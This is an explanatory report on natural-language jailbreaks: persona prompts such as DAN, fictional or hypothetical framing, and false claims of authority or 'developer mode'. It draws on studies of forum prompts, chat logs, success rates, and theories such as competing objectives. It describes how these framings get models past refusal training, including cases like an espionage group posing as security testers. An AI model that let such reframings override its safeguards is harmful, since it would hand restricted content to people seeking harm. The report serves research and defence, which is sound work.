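# Natural-language jailbreaks: personas, hypothetical framing and reassigned roles, and how far they transfer between models

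## What a plain-language jailbreak is

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse. A natural-language jailbreak is written in ordinary prose. It gives the model a character to play, sets the request inside a story, or tells the model that someone new is in charge. Its author needs a chat window and some skill with words, but no access to the model's internals. The term comes from consumer electronics. According to an explainer by the German broadcaster Deutschlandfunk, it first meant removing a manufacturer's restrictions from a device, most famously Apple's, so that the owner could install software from outside Apple's store.

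### How a chat model learns to refuse

A chat model begins with pre-training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers expose the model to billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A language model's task throughout is to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The resulting base model can continue almost any kind of text, including the unpleasant kinds that are common on the web, but developers have not yet trained it to behave as an assistant.

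Post-training turns a base model into a chat model. A taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes the steps used for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. Developers first train the base model further on a small, high-quality set of ideal assistant replies. This step is called supervised fine-tuning, or instruction tuning when the replies show how to carry out instructions. People then compare different replies to the same prompt, and developers use those comparisons to train a reward model to predict which reply people would prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the chat model towards replies that the reward model scores highly.

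Refusal training uses the same methods. The model learns to decline dangerous requests when the sample replies to them are refusals and graders prefer refusals. It acquires a tendency to respond to certain texts in a certain way. The knowledge from pre-training mostly remains, and NIST warns that attackers can target the later training to re-enable harmful capabilities. OpenAI also acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that real usage includes many rare contexts that no training process covers.

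### What the model reads, and what surrounds it

The question a person types into a chatbot, called the user message, is only part of what the model reads. It usually comes after a system message (or system prompt), in which the company that runs the application describes the model's job, for example that it is a financial assistant and should be concise. The model may also read text from retrieved documents, web pages or the output of other software.

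Developers want models to give these sources different weight. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, told the model in its October 2025 edition to obey users and developers unless an instruction falls into a category that calls for refusal or a safer partial answer (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI calls the ordering a chain of command. *SoK*, a survey of prompt-injection techniques, condensed several vendors' documents into tiers, from highest to lowest: the model-maker's hard rules and safety training, the platform's system prompt, the application developer's instructions, the user's messages, and material such as web pages and uploaded files, which has no authority (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026). By default, text from a lower tier should not override a higher one, however forcefully it is worded.

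Models are trained to follow that ordering, but the software does not enforce it. NIST attributes many weaknesses of these applications to instructions and data reaching the model through a single channel. The technology journalist Eva Wolfangel told Deutschlandfunk that the manufacturer's rules and the user's input are both text to the chatbot. Developers insert tags to mark who each passage came from, but Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that models do not reliably keep the tagged passages apart. The programmer Simon Willison summarised their research on his weblog in 2026.

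Many products therefore add safeguard classifiers, separate models that can block the user's input before it reaches the chat model, or the chat model's output before it reaches the user. The second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., 2025) describes developers as adopting "defence-in-depth", the layering of safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring so that one failure does less damage. NIST cautions that attackers can target the classifiers too, and that a classifier may fail on the same inputs as the model it guards.

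A jailbreak test can give different results on a model and on a product built around it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with an interface, content processing and other components. A prompt that defeats a bare model may fail against the product because a classifier blocked it. That failure doesn't show whether the model itself would have refused.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

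Writers often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides the instructions of an application or its user. The clearest case is indirect prompt injection, where the hostile text comes from a third party. For example, a user asks an email assistant to summarise their inbox, and one of the emails contains instructions for the assistant. The user did nothing wrong and may well be the victim.

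A jailbreaker, by contrast, is normally the user. NIST defines a jailbreak as a "direct prompting attack" by the system's primary user, meant to get around restrictions on the model's output. But the attacker's identity doesn't always separate jailbreaks from injections, since users can also inject text directly and a third party can plant a jailbreak inside a document. Damianakis and Psounis distinguish the two more sharply. They define a jailbreak by its goal and target, extracting content that safety training taught the model to withhold, and an injection by its method, overriding somebody's trusted instructions. Under these definitions the categories overlap, but neither contains the other. Making a shop's support bot recommend a competitor is only an injection, because it breaks the shop's rules without getting around safety training. A persona prompt sent to a model with no system message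 can only be a jailbreak, because there are no application instructions to override.

Older papers may not distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injection. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (Rao, Vashistha and colleagues, 2023) treats the two terms as one. In its worked example, a developer tells an application to translate English into Spanish, and a user gets it to produce a sentence in Hindi. The paper counts this as a jailbreak, but under the later distinction it is a harmless direct injection. Willison (2024) still complained that people said "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking.

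### Personas, hypotheticals and reassigned roles

Suppose a developer trains a bakery's chat model to refuse all requests for the ginger cake recipe. The model will refuse a customer who asks outright, but the customer can then reword the request. Most of the rewordings that researchers study fall into three families.

- **Persona prompts** instruct the model to answer as a named or described character. The customer asks the model to be a talkative retired baker who has never kept a secret, and puts the question to the baker.
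- **Hypothetical framing** presents the request as not real, by placing it in fiction, a thought experiment or the past. The customer asks for a scene from a novel in which an apprentice reads the recipe card aloud.
- **Role-redirection** changes who holds authority in the conversation or what job the model is doing. The customer claims to own the bakery and to have lifted the rule, or declares that the model is now a maintenance tool for printing stored recipes.

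(Had the ban stood only in the bakery's system message, with no training behind it, the same three messages would be direct prompt injections.)

The three families correspond fairly well to categories in the research literature, though authors draw the borders differently. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) sorts jailbreak techniques into seven groups. One group covers both personas and fiction, including role play, stories, jokes and "benign context" such as a supposed academic study. Another, privilege escalation, covers most of what this report calls role-redirection, including claims of administrator status, announcements that the model is already free of its rules, and even capital letters that imitate the look of a command. The persuasion group is related to all three families. Its techniques, such as flattery, urgency and appeals to a respected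 expert, also use plain prose, but they give the model a reason to comply without changing its role or the setting.

Damianakis and Psounis give a more principled reason for the grouping. They divide an attack text into several parts, including the apparent source of the instruction, the reason to comply, and the situation (the world or role in which the model is to act). An attacker changes one or more of these parts but keeps the request the same, as in the bakery example, where every version of the message asks for the same ginger cake. Personas and hypotheticals both change the situation, and a false claim of authority changes the apparent source.

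Real prompts usually mix techniques from different families. A single message may cast the model as the retired baker, set the conversation in a 1950s kitchen and add that the owner has approved. Giarrusso and colleagues collected 1,364 conversations from 48 students attacking an Italian language model. Because the students mixed techniques, the researchers labelled each conversation with all the techniques it contained, and they describe role play as a common base on which people build the rest. Damianakis and Psounis likewise found that attacks in public prompt-injection datasets usually combine several techniques. When a mixed prompt succeeds, we can't tell from the success alone whether the baker, the kitchen or the owner's approval was responsible. Only an experiment that varies one element at a time can separate them. Mixing also makes counts of prompts by type ambiguous.

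Particular wordings also become less effective over time. Wolfangel told Deutschlandfunk that simply claiming to be writing a novel or asking how people used to do a forbidden thing hardly works any more. This is one journalist's assessment of the simplest versions, and it gives little information about more elaborate ones.

### The contrast with optimised attacks

An optimised attack is a jailbreak found by algorithmic search. The standard historical example is the adversarial suffix from Zou, Wang, Kolter and Fredrikson's 2023 paper *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. The search tries to improve a number called the objective function, which, according to NIST, often reflects how likely the model is to begin its reply with an affirmative word such as "Sure". A program with access to the model's weights can compute gradients, which indicate how changes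 in the input would change that number, and use them to choose the tokens of a string that goes after the request. The finished string looks like a jumble of word fragments and punctuation. Rao and colleagues classed this attack as "lexical", because it depends on particular words or phrases, and role play as "pragmatic", because it depends on what a message means in context.

The search needs guidance because there are so many possible strings. Damianakis and Psounis put the number at about 10<sup>250</sup> for strings of 50 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000. Gradients can guide the search. A person writing a persona prompt relies instead on an understanding of how people talk, which narrows the options to a few sensible sentences before the first attempt.

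The two kinds of attack make different demands:

| | Natural-language jailbreak | Gradient-computed suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | None | Required for at least one model, though an open-weight stand-in may serve |
| Queries to the target | One or more, depending on the writer's luck and patience | Possibly few, if the search runs on a stand-in |
| Skill | Command of language; Rao and colleagues note that non-experts succeed | Programming, some machine learning, and hardware to run a model |
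| Readability | Ordinary prose | Usually gibberish |

Readable jailbreaks are harder to catch with one defence that NIST lists, which flags inputs with high perplexity, roughly how improbable the text is according to a language model. A jailbreak written as a paragraph about a retired baker doesn't stand out on that measure the way a string of fragments does. Attackers can add low perplexity to the search objective, though, so an optimised attack need not be gibberish.

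A hybrid method, which NIST calls automated model-based red teaming, uses an attacker model to write candidate prompts, a target model to answer them and a judge model to score the answers. The process repeats with no human revising the text and no access to weights. The resulting prompt can read exactly like a persona prompt that a person wrote. Results reported for "human-readable" attacks may therefore reflect an automated search that takes more effort than writing a prompt by hand, and any claim that such attacks are easy has to account for that effort.

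### Success rates, universality and transfer

Researchers summarise the strength of a jailbreak as its attack success rate, or ASR, the share of attempts that a judge counts as successes. For $N$ attempts, with $q_i$ the harmful request in attempt $i$ and $y_i$ the model's response,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J(q_i, y_i),$$

where $J$ is 1 if the judge rules the attempt a success and 0 otherwise. The judge may be a person, another model or a written rubric, and a change of judge can change the rate without any change in the responses.

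Models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same prompt can fail once and succeed on the next try. An ASR therefore estimates a probability, and only for the prompts that the researchers tested. Damianakis and Psounis define the attacker's aim as the highest success probability that any text could reach, which no experiment measures. If one template scores 5%, a better one may exist, so NIST warns that evaluations may understate what people with more time or luck can achieve.

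Many studies test templates, which are fixed texts wrapped around different requests. This lets researchers test whether a jailbreak is general, in either of two senses. A universal jailbreak is a single template that works on most harmful requests in a domain when used on one model, though the threshold for "most" varies by study. A jailbreak transfers if the prompt works on a model other than the one it was found on or written for.

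A jailbreak can have either property without the other. A wrapper that extracts every secret recipe from one bakery's model but none from its rival's is universal but does not transfer. If a story works on six different models but extracts only the ginger cake recipe, it transfers without being universal. Zou and colleagues claimed both properties for their suffixes in their paper's title. The transfer claim mattered because it meant that an attacker could compute a suffix on an open-weight model and use it against a closed one.

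Natural-language jailbreaks are reputed to be the most common kind, the easiest to carry out and the most likely to transfer between models. Estimates of how common they are depend on whether one counts prompts people post, prompts people send, or prompts that lead to harm. The effort they require depends on how many attempts and how much expertise and time a success takes against a current product with its classifiers switched on. Transfer can be from one developer's model to another's or from a model to its successor, which the developer may have trained on the prompts that worked against the earlier version.

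## What users write: forums, chat logs and reported misuse

Some papers assert that plain-language jailbreaks are the most common kind without counting the alternatives. In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) say they studied prompts that read as natural text because these are "some of the most prevalent ones due to the low barrier of entry", but their collection left out other kinds. The available counts come mainly from public sites where people post prompts and from conversation logs, with a few more cases from accounts of real attacks.

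### Prompts on public sites

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, gathered prompts from three Reddit forums, six Discord chat servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two open datasets. In the first version of the paper, they counted 666 jailbreaks among 6,387 prompts. The final version covers December 2022 to December 2023 and includes 1,405 jailbreaks among 15,140 prompts, or 9.3%. This percentage doesn't measure how often people try to jailbreak a chatbot, because the researchers sought out places where people share jailbreaks, including a forum devoted to them. They relied mostly on users' own tags to tell jailbreaks from ordinary prompts. They then had three people relabel a sample of 400 prompts, and the three almost always agreed with one another.

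Many posted jailbreaks are near-copies. Shen and colleagues compared every pair of prompts and sorted them into 131 clusters of similar wording, which they call "communities". About 91% of these clusters held fewer than nine prompts and typically appeared on two sources over 42 days. The eleven larger clusters appeared on seven sources over 208 days on average.

Most of the eleven fit the three families from the previous section. One turns the chatbot into a character without rules, and another has it answer twice, the second time as a character who contradicts the first answer. Others set up a fictional world or ask for the answer as a narrative. Two use role-redirection, one by announcing a privileged mode and the other by declaring the conversation exempt from the usual ethical rules. The researchers don't mention a cipher or a computed string in their descriptions of any of the eleven.

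Of the 803 accounts that posted a jailbreak, 632 did so only once. But 28 accounts refined and shared jailbreaks for over 100 days, averaging nine prompts each. The most active of these posted 36 prompts on three Discord servers in 250 days.

*Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) examines 78 prompts taken from a single website, Jailbreak Chat, between February 11 and April 27, 2023. It labels each prompt with one or more of ten patterns, grouped into three types. "Pretending" appeared in 76 of the 78 prompts (97.44%). "Privilege escalation", an attempt to break the restrictions outright, appeared in 18%, and "attention shifting", which disguises the request as another task such as translation or running a program, appeared in 6%.

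Giving ChatGPT a character to play was the standard method on this website in early 2023. The paper lists 1,750 attempts under character role play, at 25 attempts per prompt for each topic, so 70 of the 78 prompts used it. Only two presented the request as a research experiment. These counts suggest that the 97% isn't just a result of the broad definition of pretending, which covers any prompt that changes the context of the conversation while still seeking an answer to the same question.

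In *JailbreakLens*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2024) sorted the sentences in Liu and colleagues' prompts into eight components, such as setting the scene, describing the character and constraining the output. Descriptions of the character make up about 43% of the sentences in their table, and most of these describe someone free of ethical constraints and responsibility. The slot for the harmful question takes up about 5%. A typical template is thus a long character description with one blank for the harmful question, so someone who copies it can reuse it by changing only the question.

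Yu and colleagues built a larger collection of 448 prompts from Reddit, Discord, GitHub and prompt-sharing sites. They too found role play, imagined scenarios and simulated AI models among the recurring patterns. But this is not independent confirmation, because the studies' sources overlap. Yu and colleagues and Shen and colleagues both collected prompts from Jailbreak Chat, where Liu and colleagues got all of theirs, and both also used the website FlowGPT and the same two Reddit forums. The studies therefore cover much the same online communities during their first year.

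### The DAN persona

The most famous persona prompt is DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". It asks ChatGPT to play a second AI that has no rules, and repeats this at length. The earliest example in Shen and colleagues' data appeared on a Reddit forum for ChatGPT prompts on January 8, 2023, less than six weeks after ChatGPT's release. Variants reached other forums and Discord about a month later. The original version and its close relatives stopped spreading after October 2023, possibly because OpenAI kept blocking them.

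Users numbered the versions of DAN like software. Liu and colleagues tested four of them, with 200 attempts each. DAN 5.0 succeeded in 93 attempts, DAN 7.0 in 196, DAN 8.6 in 197 and DAN 9.0 in all 200. The researchers attribute the oldest version's low score to OpenAI having learned to recognise it by then, so the later versions were not necessarily better written. A version that failed in their test may well have worked when it was new.

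DAN's many versions also complicate the counts. Yu and colleagues removed duplicates from their collection but kept every variant of well-known prompts such as DAN, so a count of prompts partly measures how often people copied a popular idea. Shen and colleagues' clusters partly correct for this, since near-copies fall into the same cluster.

The idea behind DAN has outlasted the original prompt. In the student exercise run by Giarrusso and colleagues, students combined role play with other techniques 331 times. In 240 of those cases the character was another AI, as in DAN. Students used actual DAN prompts in 22 conversations and succeeded in seven. The target was a small model with seven billion parameters, so these results don't show how well DAN works against current commercial products.

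### How well the posted prompts worked

Many of the prompts people post might not work, so Shen and colleagues tested five from each of the eleven larger clusters. They combined each prompt with 390 questions, 30 for each of 13 topics that OpenAI's usage policy restricted, and ran every combination five times on each of six models, for 107,250 samples per model. They counted an attempt as a success if the response answered the question rather than refusing it or only describing the subject. They also asked the questions without any jailbreak.

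| Model (developer) | Asked directly | Average over 55 jailbreaks | Most effective jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 44.2% | 68.5% | 99.9% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 52.8% | 55.5% | 91.0% |
| ChatGLM (Zhipu AI) | 59.7% | 68.1% | 97.3% |
| Dolly (Databricks) | 85.7% | 87.0% | 93.9% |
| Vicuna (LMSYS) | 47.7% | 65.6% | 95.0% |

The second column should be read against the first, because many of the questions needed no jailbreak. The policy restricted topics such as legal and financial advice that the models discussed freely. GPT-3.5 answered 97% of the questions about political lobbying when asked directly but only 90% with a jailbreak, partly because some personas led it to refuse anything outside the role. Dolly had hardly any refusal training to bypass. On questions about illegal activity, which GPT-3.5 normally refused, jailbreaks raised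 its answer rate from 5% to 52% on average and to 100% with the best prompt.

Five prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest of these had been online for over 240 days. Less popular prompts were only slightly less effective on GPT-3.5. Shen and colleagues sampled 129 prompts from the smaller clusters, which averaged a 64% success rate, and 16 of them exceeded 95%. These results are for models from the first half of 2023. On the version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI released that November, the average success rate for the popular prompts had dropped to 10%.

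### One prompt, several labels

Counts by type also depend on where a taxonomy draws its lines. Four taxonomies from 2023 to 2026 map onto the three families as follows:

| Taxonomy | Persona prompts | Hypothetical framing | Role-redirection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (2023) | Pretending: character role play | Pretending: research experiment | Privilege escalation |
| Yu and colleagues (2024) | Role play: defined persona; virtual AI simulation | Role play: imagined scenario; some disguised intent | Virtual AI simulation: superior mode |
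| Giarrusso and colleagues (2025) | Impersonation and fiction: role play | Impersonation and fiction: fictional or benign framing | Privilege escalation; some goal-conflicting attacks |
| Damianakis and Psounis (2026) | Scenario framing: persona | Scenario framing: simulation, fiction, game | Scenario framing, social engineering or structural spoofing |

All four schemes include personas and fiction, but they classify role-redirection differently. If a user tells the model that it is now in developer mode, Liu et al. and Giarrusso et al. would classify the prompt as privilege escalation, and Yu et al. would call it a simulated AI with enhanced privileges. Damianakis and Psounis would put it under scenario framing, together with personas, because it changes the model's supposed situation.

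Damianakis and Psounis distinguish a persona given to the model from a role claimed by the user, which older schemes mostly don't do. They classify the first as scenario framing and the second as social engineering, because a claimed role gives the model a reason to comply. In the bakery example, a customer who tells the model to be a retired baker is using scenario framing, while one who claims to be the owner is using social engineering. If that claim comes inside a fake system tag, it is structural spoofing, an imitation of the conversation's trusted format. All of these except the fake tag are ordinary prose, so a drop in "scenario framing" from one dataset to the next doesn't necessarily mean a drop in plain-language attacks.

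Most of these differences don't change the finding that role play is the most common technique in public collections, but the exact share of role-redirection depends heavily on who is counting.

### Prompts in conversations

Chat logs avoid one weakness of forums, where people post what they think others will want to see. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) drew on two large collections of real chatbot conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, whose users had not been asked to attack the models. The researchers started with single-turn conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged. They then ran the prompts through a small model with light safety training and kept the roughly 16,850 that drew a harmful response. They read about 200 of these by hand to define 35 starting tactics, then had GPT-4 label the rest and propose new tactics.

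GPT-4 found 105,438 uses of tactics, which the researchers merged into 5,688 clusters. The average prompt contained about six tactics. These are much more specific than the three families, and they cover style and format as well as context. The tactics that the researchers considered new include opening with a content warning, blaming the model in advance for not complying, and presenting the harm humorously, all of which use plain language. Users evidently invent far more ways of asking than the famous templates cover.

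The researchers also conclude that chat logs contain a wider variety of tactics than collections of known jailbreaks, though the comparison is weaker than it looks. The logs yielded eleven times as many distinct tactics as the 666 prompts from Shen and colleagues' first version, but from 25 times as many prompts. Both sources had nearly the same number of tactics per prompt.

More importantly, the filters affected which attempts were counted. A prompt was kept only if it succeeded against the small model, so the remaining logs contain few attempts that failed against every model. The moderation tool would probably also have missed a conversation written in cipher on both sides, and the study would then have excluded it.

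Giarrusso and colleagues kept the failed attempts from the students' exercise, which made up 86% of the conversations. Impersonation and fiction appeared in 51% of the conversations, more than any other group of techniques. Encoding and obfuscation appeared in 10%, and privilege escalation in 7%. The students had two hours each and no way to run an optimisation, so the exercise could not have shown that optimised attacks were popular. They could still paste in strings that earlier research had found by computer, and the 51 conversations in which they did so had a success rate of 23.5%, compared with 15.1% for impersonation and fiction.

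Jailbreak attempts are common outside classrooms too. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), a user survey, found 228 people who had tried to jailbreak a chatbot, 168 men and 60 women. Its percentages imply that they were roughly a quarter of the chatbot users in the sample. Many wanted to test the limits, amuse themselves or get information the chatbot had refused them. The newest and longest-standing users tried it more often than the rest. These figures suggest that the typical jailbreaker is more curious than malicious, though they count people rather than types of prompt.

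### Skilled attackers and reported misuse

If most jailbreakers are curious amateurs, they may prefer different techniques from people with more at stake. In November 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that a group it labelled GTG-1002 had used a plain-language method in an espionage campaign. The operators presented their work to Claude as legitimate security testing. This is role-redirection because it recasts Claude's job from helping an intruder to helping a defender.

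The cover story is effective because security testers really do ask for help breaking into systems, with their clients' permission, and a model that refused all such requests would be useless to them. The case shows that attackers use such framings in real operations, but not how often, since a published account of one campaign leaves out any misuse that the company missed or chose not to describe.

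Expert attackers appear to rely more on ciphers than on plain language. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) assembled 28 jailbreaks from Anthropic's bug bounty programme, specialists at the British and American AI safety institutes, and academic papers. Nineteen used ciphers to disguise the model's input and output. The other nine used techniques such as role play, prompt injection and computed suffixes, so fewer than a third could be plain-language jailbreaks in the sense used here. The researchers chose the 28 for broad coverage, not at random, but most came from experienced people attacking the safeguards of deployed systems, the group least likely to be represented on forums.

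Damianakis and Psounis found a similar shift in prompt injection. They compared 4,663 attack templates from existing benchmarks with a random sample of 4,000 from a competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant and could adapt to its defences. Scenario framing, which includes personas and fiction, appeared in 14% of the benchmark templates and 4% of the competition ones. Obfuscation was much more common in the competition sample (69%, compared with 5% in the benchmarks), as were imitations of trusted formatting (76%, compared with 35%).

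But social engineering also rose, from 29% to 67%. This category includes false claims of authority, invented reasons and appeals to emotion, all written as ordinary sentences. The obfuscation figure also includes some readable text, because Damianakis and Psounis count rewording and translation as obfuscation. Attackers facing a live defence largely gave up personas, but many kept using plain language for other purposes. The targets in this competition were applications with tools and trusted instructions, so the shares may not apply to attempts to extract a forbidden answer from a chatbot.

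They also examined thirteen injection attacks on real products that became public between 2024 and 2026. All thirteen used a direct instruction, two also used scenario framing, and two used social engineering. They warn that this set is small and leans towards systems connected to tools.

Experts are probably interested in ciphers partly because defences often check only plain English, while the models they protect can interpret much more. A beginner using a model without such defences has no need for a cipher.

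### Why people choose prose

Liu and colleagues explain the popularity of pretending by how little the writer needs to know. The writer only has to change the setting of the conversation, whereas a translation trick requires two languages and a prompt that invokes "sudo mode" requires knowing that *sudo* is a command for running programs with an administrator's rights. People also role-play with chatbots for harmless reasons. When Shen and colleagues mapped their prompts by meaning, most of the jailbreaks lay close to ordinary prompts for games and stories, so a person who has played a text adventure with ChatGPT already knows most of the method.

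Prose jailbreaks are also easy to pass on. Anyone can paste a template into a chat window, swap in a different question and edit a sentence that no longer works. If the model objects to a particular part of the request, the writer can try another story. Replies give no such guidance to someone editing a computed suffix by hand, because a person can't reason about what changing a few of its characters means. Forum comments let a group revise prompts together. Shen and colleagues found that discussions under posted jailbreaks were often about whether the prompt worked.

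Yu and colleagues tested directly whether this requires expertise. They had 92 people with varied backgrounds write jailbreaks, and found that participants often succeeded whatever their knowledge of language models. Some of them came up with patterns that the researchers hadn't seen in their 448 collected prompts. (The models were those of 2023 or early 2024, and how much effort a current product demands is a separate matter.)

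Some jailbreaks that don't rely on prose also need no optimisation, however. All 28 jailbreaks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* are fixed templates, with an encoding step for the ciphers, and none needs a language model to construct it. Once someone has worked out a cipher attack, others can reuse it without any search, but devising it takes a technical idea, which a prose jailbreak doesn't require.

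### What the samples miss

The most obvious gap is prompts that their authors keep entirely private, which never enter a dataset. Shen and colleagues saw Discord users ask others not to repost certain jailbreaks publicly, so that developers wouldn't notice them. One cluster of jailbreaks took 109 days to spread from Discord to websites and 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit. Companies also hold far larger records than researchers do. Damianakis and Psounis mention over 40 million unpublished raw entries from Gandalf, a game by the security company Lakera in which players try to trick a model.

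Collections of jailbreak prompts from users also leave out failed attempts. Yu and colleagues discarded prompts that forum users had voted down, and Liu and colleagues describe their prompts as verified jailbreaks. Two prompt-injection competitions kept every submission, and only about 2% of the distinct ones achieved their goal, according to Damianakis and Psounis. If persona prompts make up most of the successes on a forum, that may only be because users try them most often.

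People who automate attacks have little reason to post their prompts, and their programs can produce more in an hour than a forum does in a year. Yu and colleagues built a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a failed jailbreak and checks the result. It turned 729 of 766 failed prompts into successful ones. Anyone who found those 729 prompts in a log would count them as plain-language jailbreaks, even though a program rewrote them.

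Finally, forum users tend to share prompts that others can reuse. A template with a memorable name spreads more easily than a long conversation that gradually gets a model to comply, or a story that suits only one question. Forum posts therefore overrepresent named personas compared with looser kinds of prose. They probably also underrepresent some ciphers and suffixes, although people can share those as templates.

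There is good evidence that plain-language jailbreaks were the most common kind among prompts ordinary users posted in 2023, and that personas were their most common form. Chat logs and the students' exercise make it likely that plain-language jailbreaks are also the most common kind among those ordinary users type in general. In the small samples available, skilled attackers facing layered defences tended to use ciphers and imitated formatting. Nobody has published a count of jailbreaks that led to harm, so the share of those that used plain language is unknown.

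## Why refusal training leaves room for reframed requests

A persona prompt usually states the harmful request openly, yet a model that refuses the bare question may answer it after a few paragraphs about a character. Researchers have offered several overlapping explanations, most of them in 2023. Some concern how developers train models, some concern how models continue text, and one is a theorem. They lead to different expectations about which prompts should work on more than one model.

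### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, attribute jailbreaks to two weaknesses in how developers train models for safety.

They call one of these **competing objectives**. Developers train the same model to predict text, follow instructions and avoid harm. These aims rarely conflict in ordinary use, but a user can write a message that makes them conflict. Suppose the bakery's customer tells the model to stay in character as the retired baker at all times. A refusal would protect the recipe but break an instruction that is harmless in itself, and post-training penalises models for refusing harmless instructions.

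The other weakness is **mismatched generalisation**. Pre-training covers many more kinds of text than refusal training, so a model can learn to handle a kind of input without learning to refuse harmful requests written that way. Wei and colleagues' main example is Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 probably learned to read Base64 during pre-training, but its refusal training probably contained no Base64 requests.

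The researchers tried 30 prompting methods, including a control, on 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing, and labelled the answers by hand. To test whether competing objectives were at work, they changed only one part of a prompt. Prompts that told GPT-4 to begin its reply cooperatively succeeded on 22% of requests, but only 6% when the required opening was a neutral greeting. Prompts that banned the usual wording of refusals succeeded on 25%, but on none when the rules were reversed. So the content of the instructions mattered, not just the extra text around the request. With only 32 requests, though, these results amount to seven successes against two and eight against none, and neither prompt used a persona.

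Wei and colleagues classify personas as a case of competing objectives. DAN's long list of instructions about the character exploits the model's training to follow instructions. Its fixed label for the character's replies exploits the model's training to predict text, because a refusal would be an unlikely continuation. They explain four popular role-play prompts from the Jailbreak Chat website in much the same way. Two of these use role-redirection by announcing a developer mode, and they succeeded on about half of the requests to GPT-4. A third, the Evil Confidant persona, failed every time as a user message but succeeded on 53% of the same requests when the researchers put it in the system message, which has more authority.

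Hypothetical framing is harder to classify because it may involve both competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) lists claims of an educational or research purpose under competing objectives, because they appeal to the model's training to be helpful. But a fictional or historical setting may also take a request outside the examples in refusal training. One of Wei and colleagues' plain-language examples of mismatched generalisation asks for the harmful content as an encyclopaedia article. This worked on 38% of requests to GPT-4 and none to Claude v1.3, an Anthropic model from April 2023.

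The Claude results also make it doubtful that personas depend on competing objectives alone. There is evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play. Three of the four Jailbreak Chat prompts failed on every request to it, including one that succeeded on 75% of requests to GPT-4, and the fourth succeeded on 9%. (The paper's text gives 0% for all role-play attacks, but its results table doesn't.) If personas worked only because following instructions and refusing harm inevitably conflict, extra training on role play shouldn't have stopped them so thoroughly, so gaps in the refusal examples were probably part of the reason they worked. The extra training also made Claude refuse even a harmless request inside these role-play prompts. It didn't carry over to other methods, and for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the attacks succeeded on Claude.

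Wei and colleagues argue that larger models and more data won't remove either weakness. The training objective behind InstructGPT rewards preferred answers but penalises the model for moving too far from the base model, so the objective itself trades safety off against text prediction. And as models learn to read more formats, refusal training has more to cover. GPT-4 could follow Base64 instructions, for example, but GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't. In their own tests of personas, however, GPT-4 was the more resistant model. The prompt that succeeded on 75% of requests to GPT-4 succeeded on 97% of those to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Both models could already read English prose, so GPT-4's greater ability gave its refusal training nothing extra to cover here, and its better training could reduce the success rate.

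Later work is consistent with the idea of competing objectives but doesn't confirm it. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) found that training models on harmless reasoning problems made them more likely to comply with harmful requests, even with no jailbreak in the prompt. In their written reasoning, the models came to treat the requests as less harmful. We would expect this if training for one objective weakens another, but a small amount of safety training largely corrected it, so the balance between objectives can be changed. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* tested whether techniques that a model resists one at a time can succeed in combination, and presents its results as confirming mismatched generalisation. A combination may well be unlike anything in refusal training, but it also gives the model more instructions to follow, so competing objectives could explain the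 same result.

That flexibility weakens the whole scheme, because one can fit either label to most successful jailbreaks afterwards. Wei and colleagues had no access to the training data or internals of GPT-4 and Claude, and they describe their confirmation as indirect. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the specific reasons for these failures "insufficiently understood". Direct evidence has to come from inside models. According to a summary in *Jailbreak Context Lingers* (2026), researchers have since identified model components in which safety and text continuation compete.

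### The assistant as a character

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) starts from the fact that a base model continues text. A developer can turn one into a simple chatbot by placing a hidden passage before the conversation. The passage is laid out like the start of a play, with a description of a helpful assistant and some sample dialogue. The model then continues the script with what such an assistant would plausibly say.

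The user also writes part of this script. As the conversation grows, the user's text can extend or override the short opening description, which changes the most plausible next line. After a customer has written three paragraphs about a talkative retired baker, a polite refusal from a corporate assistant would be an odd continuation.

Shanahan and colleagues describe a chatbot as having a range of possible characters that fit the conversation so far, rather than as an actor who has settled on one part. Each new sentence narrows the range. They compare this to a game of twenty questions in which the model never chooses an object. If the guesser gives up, the model names something that fits all its earlier replies, and if the guesser regenerates that reply, it may name something else. The characters come from the novels, screenplays and articles in the training data. They include the rogue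 AI of science fiction, which may be one reason why DAN and similar jailbreaks so often cast the model as another AI.

Shanahan and colleagues say that with a chatbot it is "role-play all the way down". On this view, a jailbreak shows that the base model can produce disagreeable characters, rather than releasing a hidden true self. One would expect this ability in a model trained on so much human writing.

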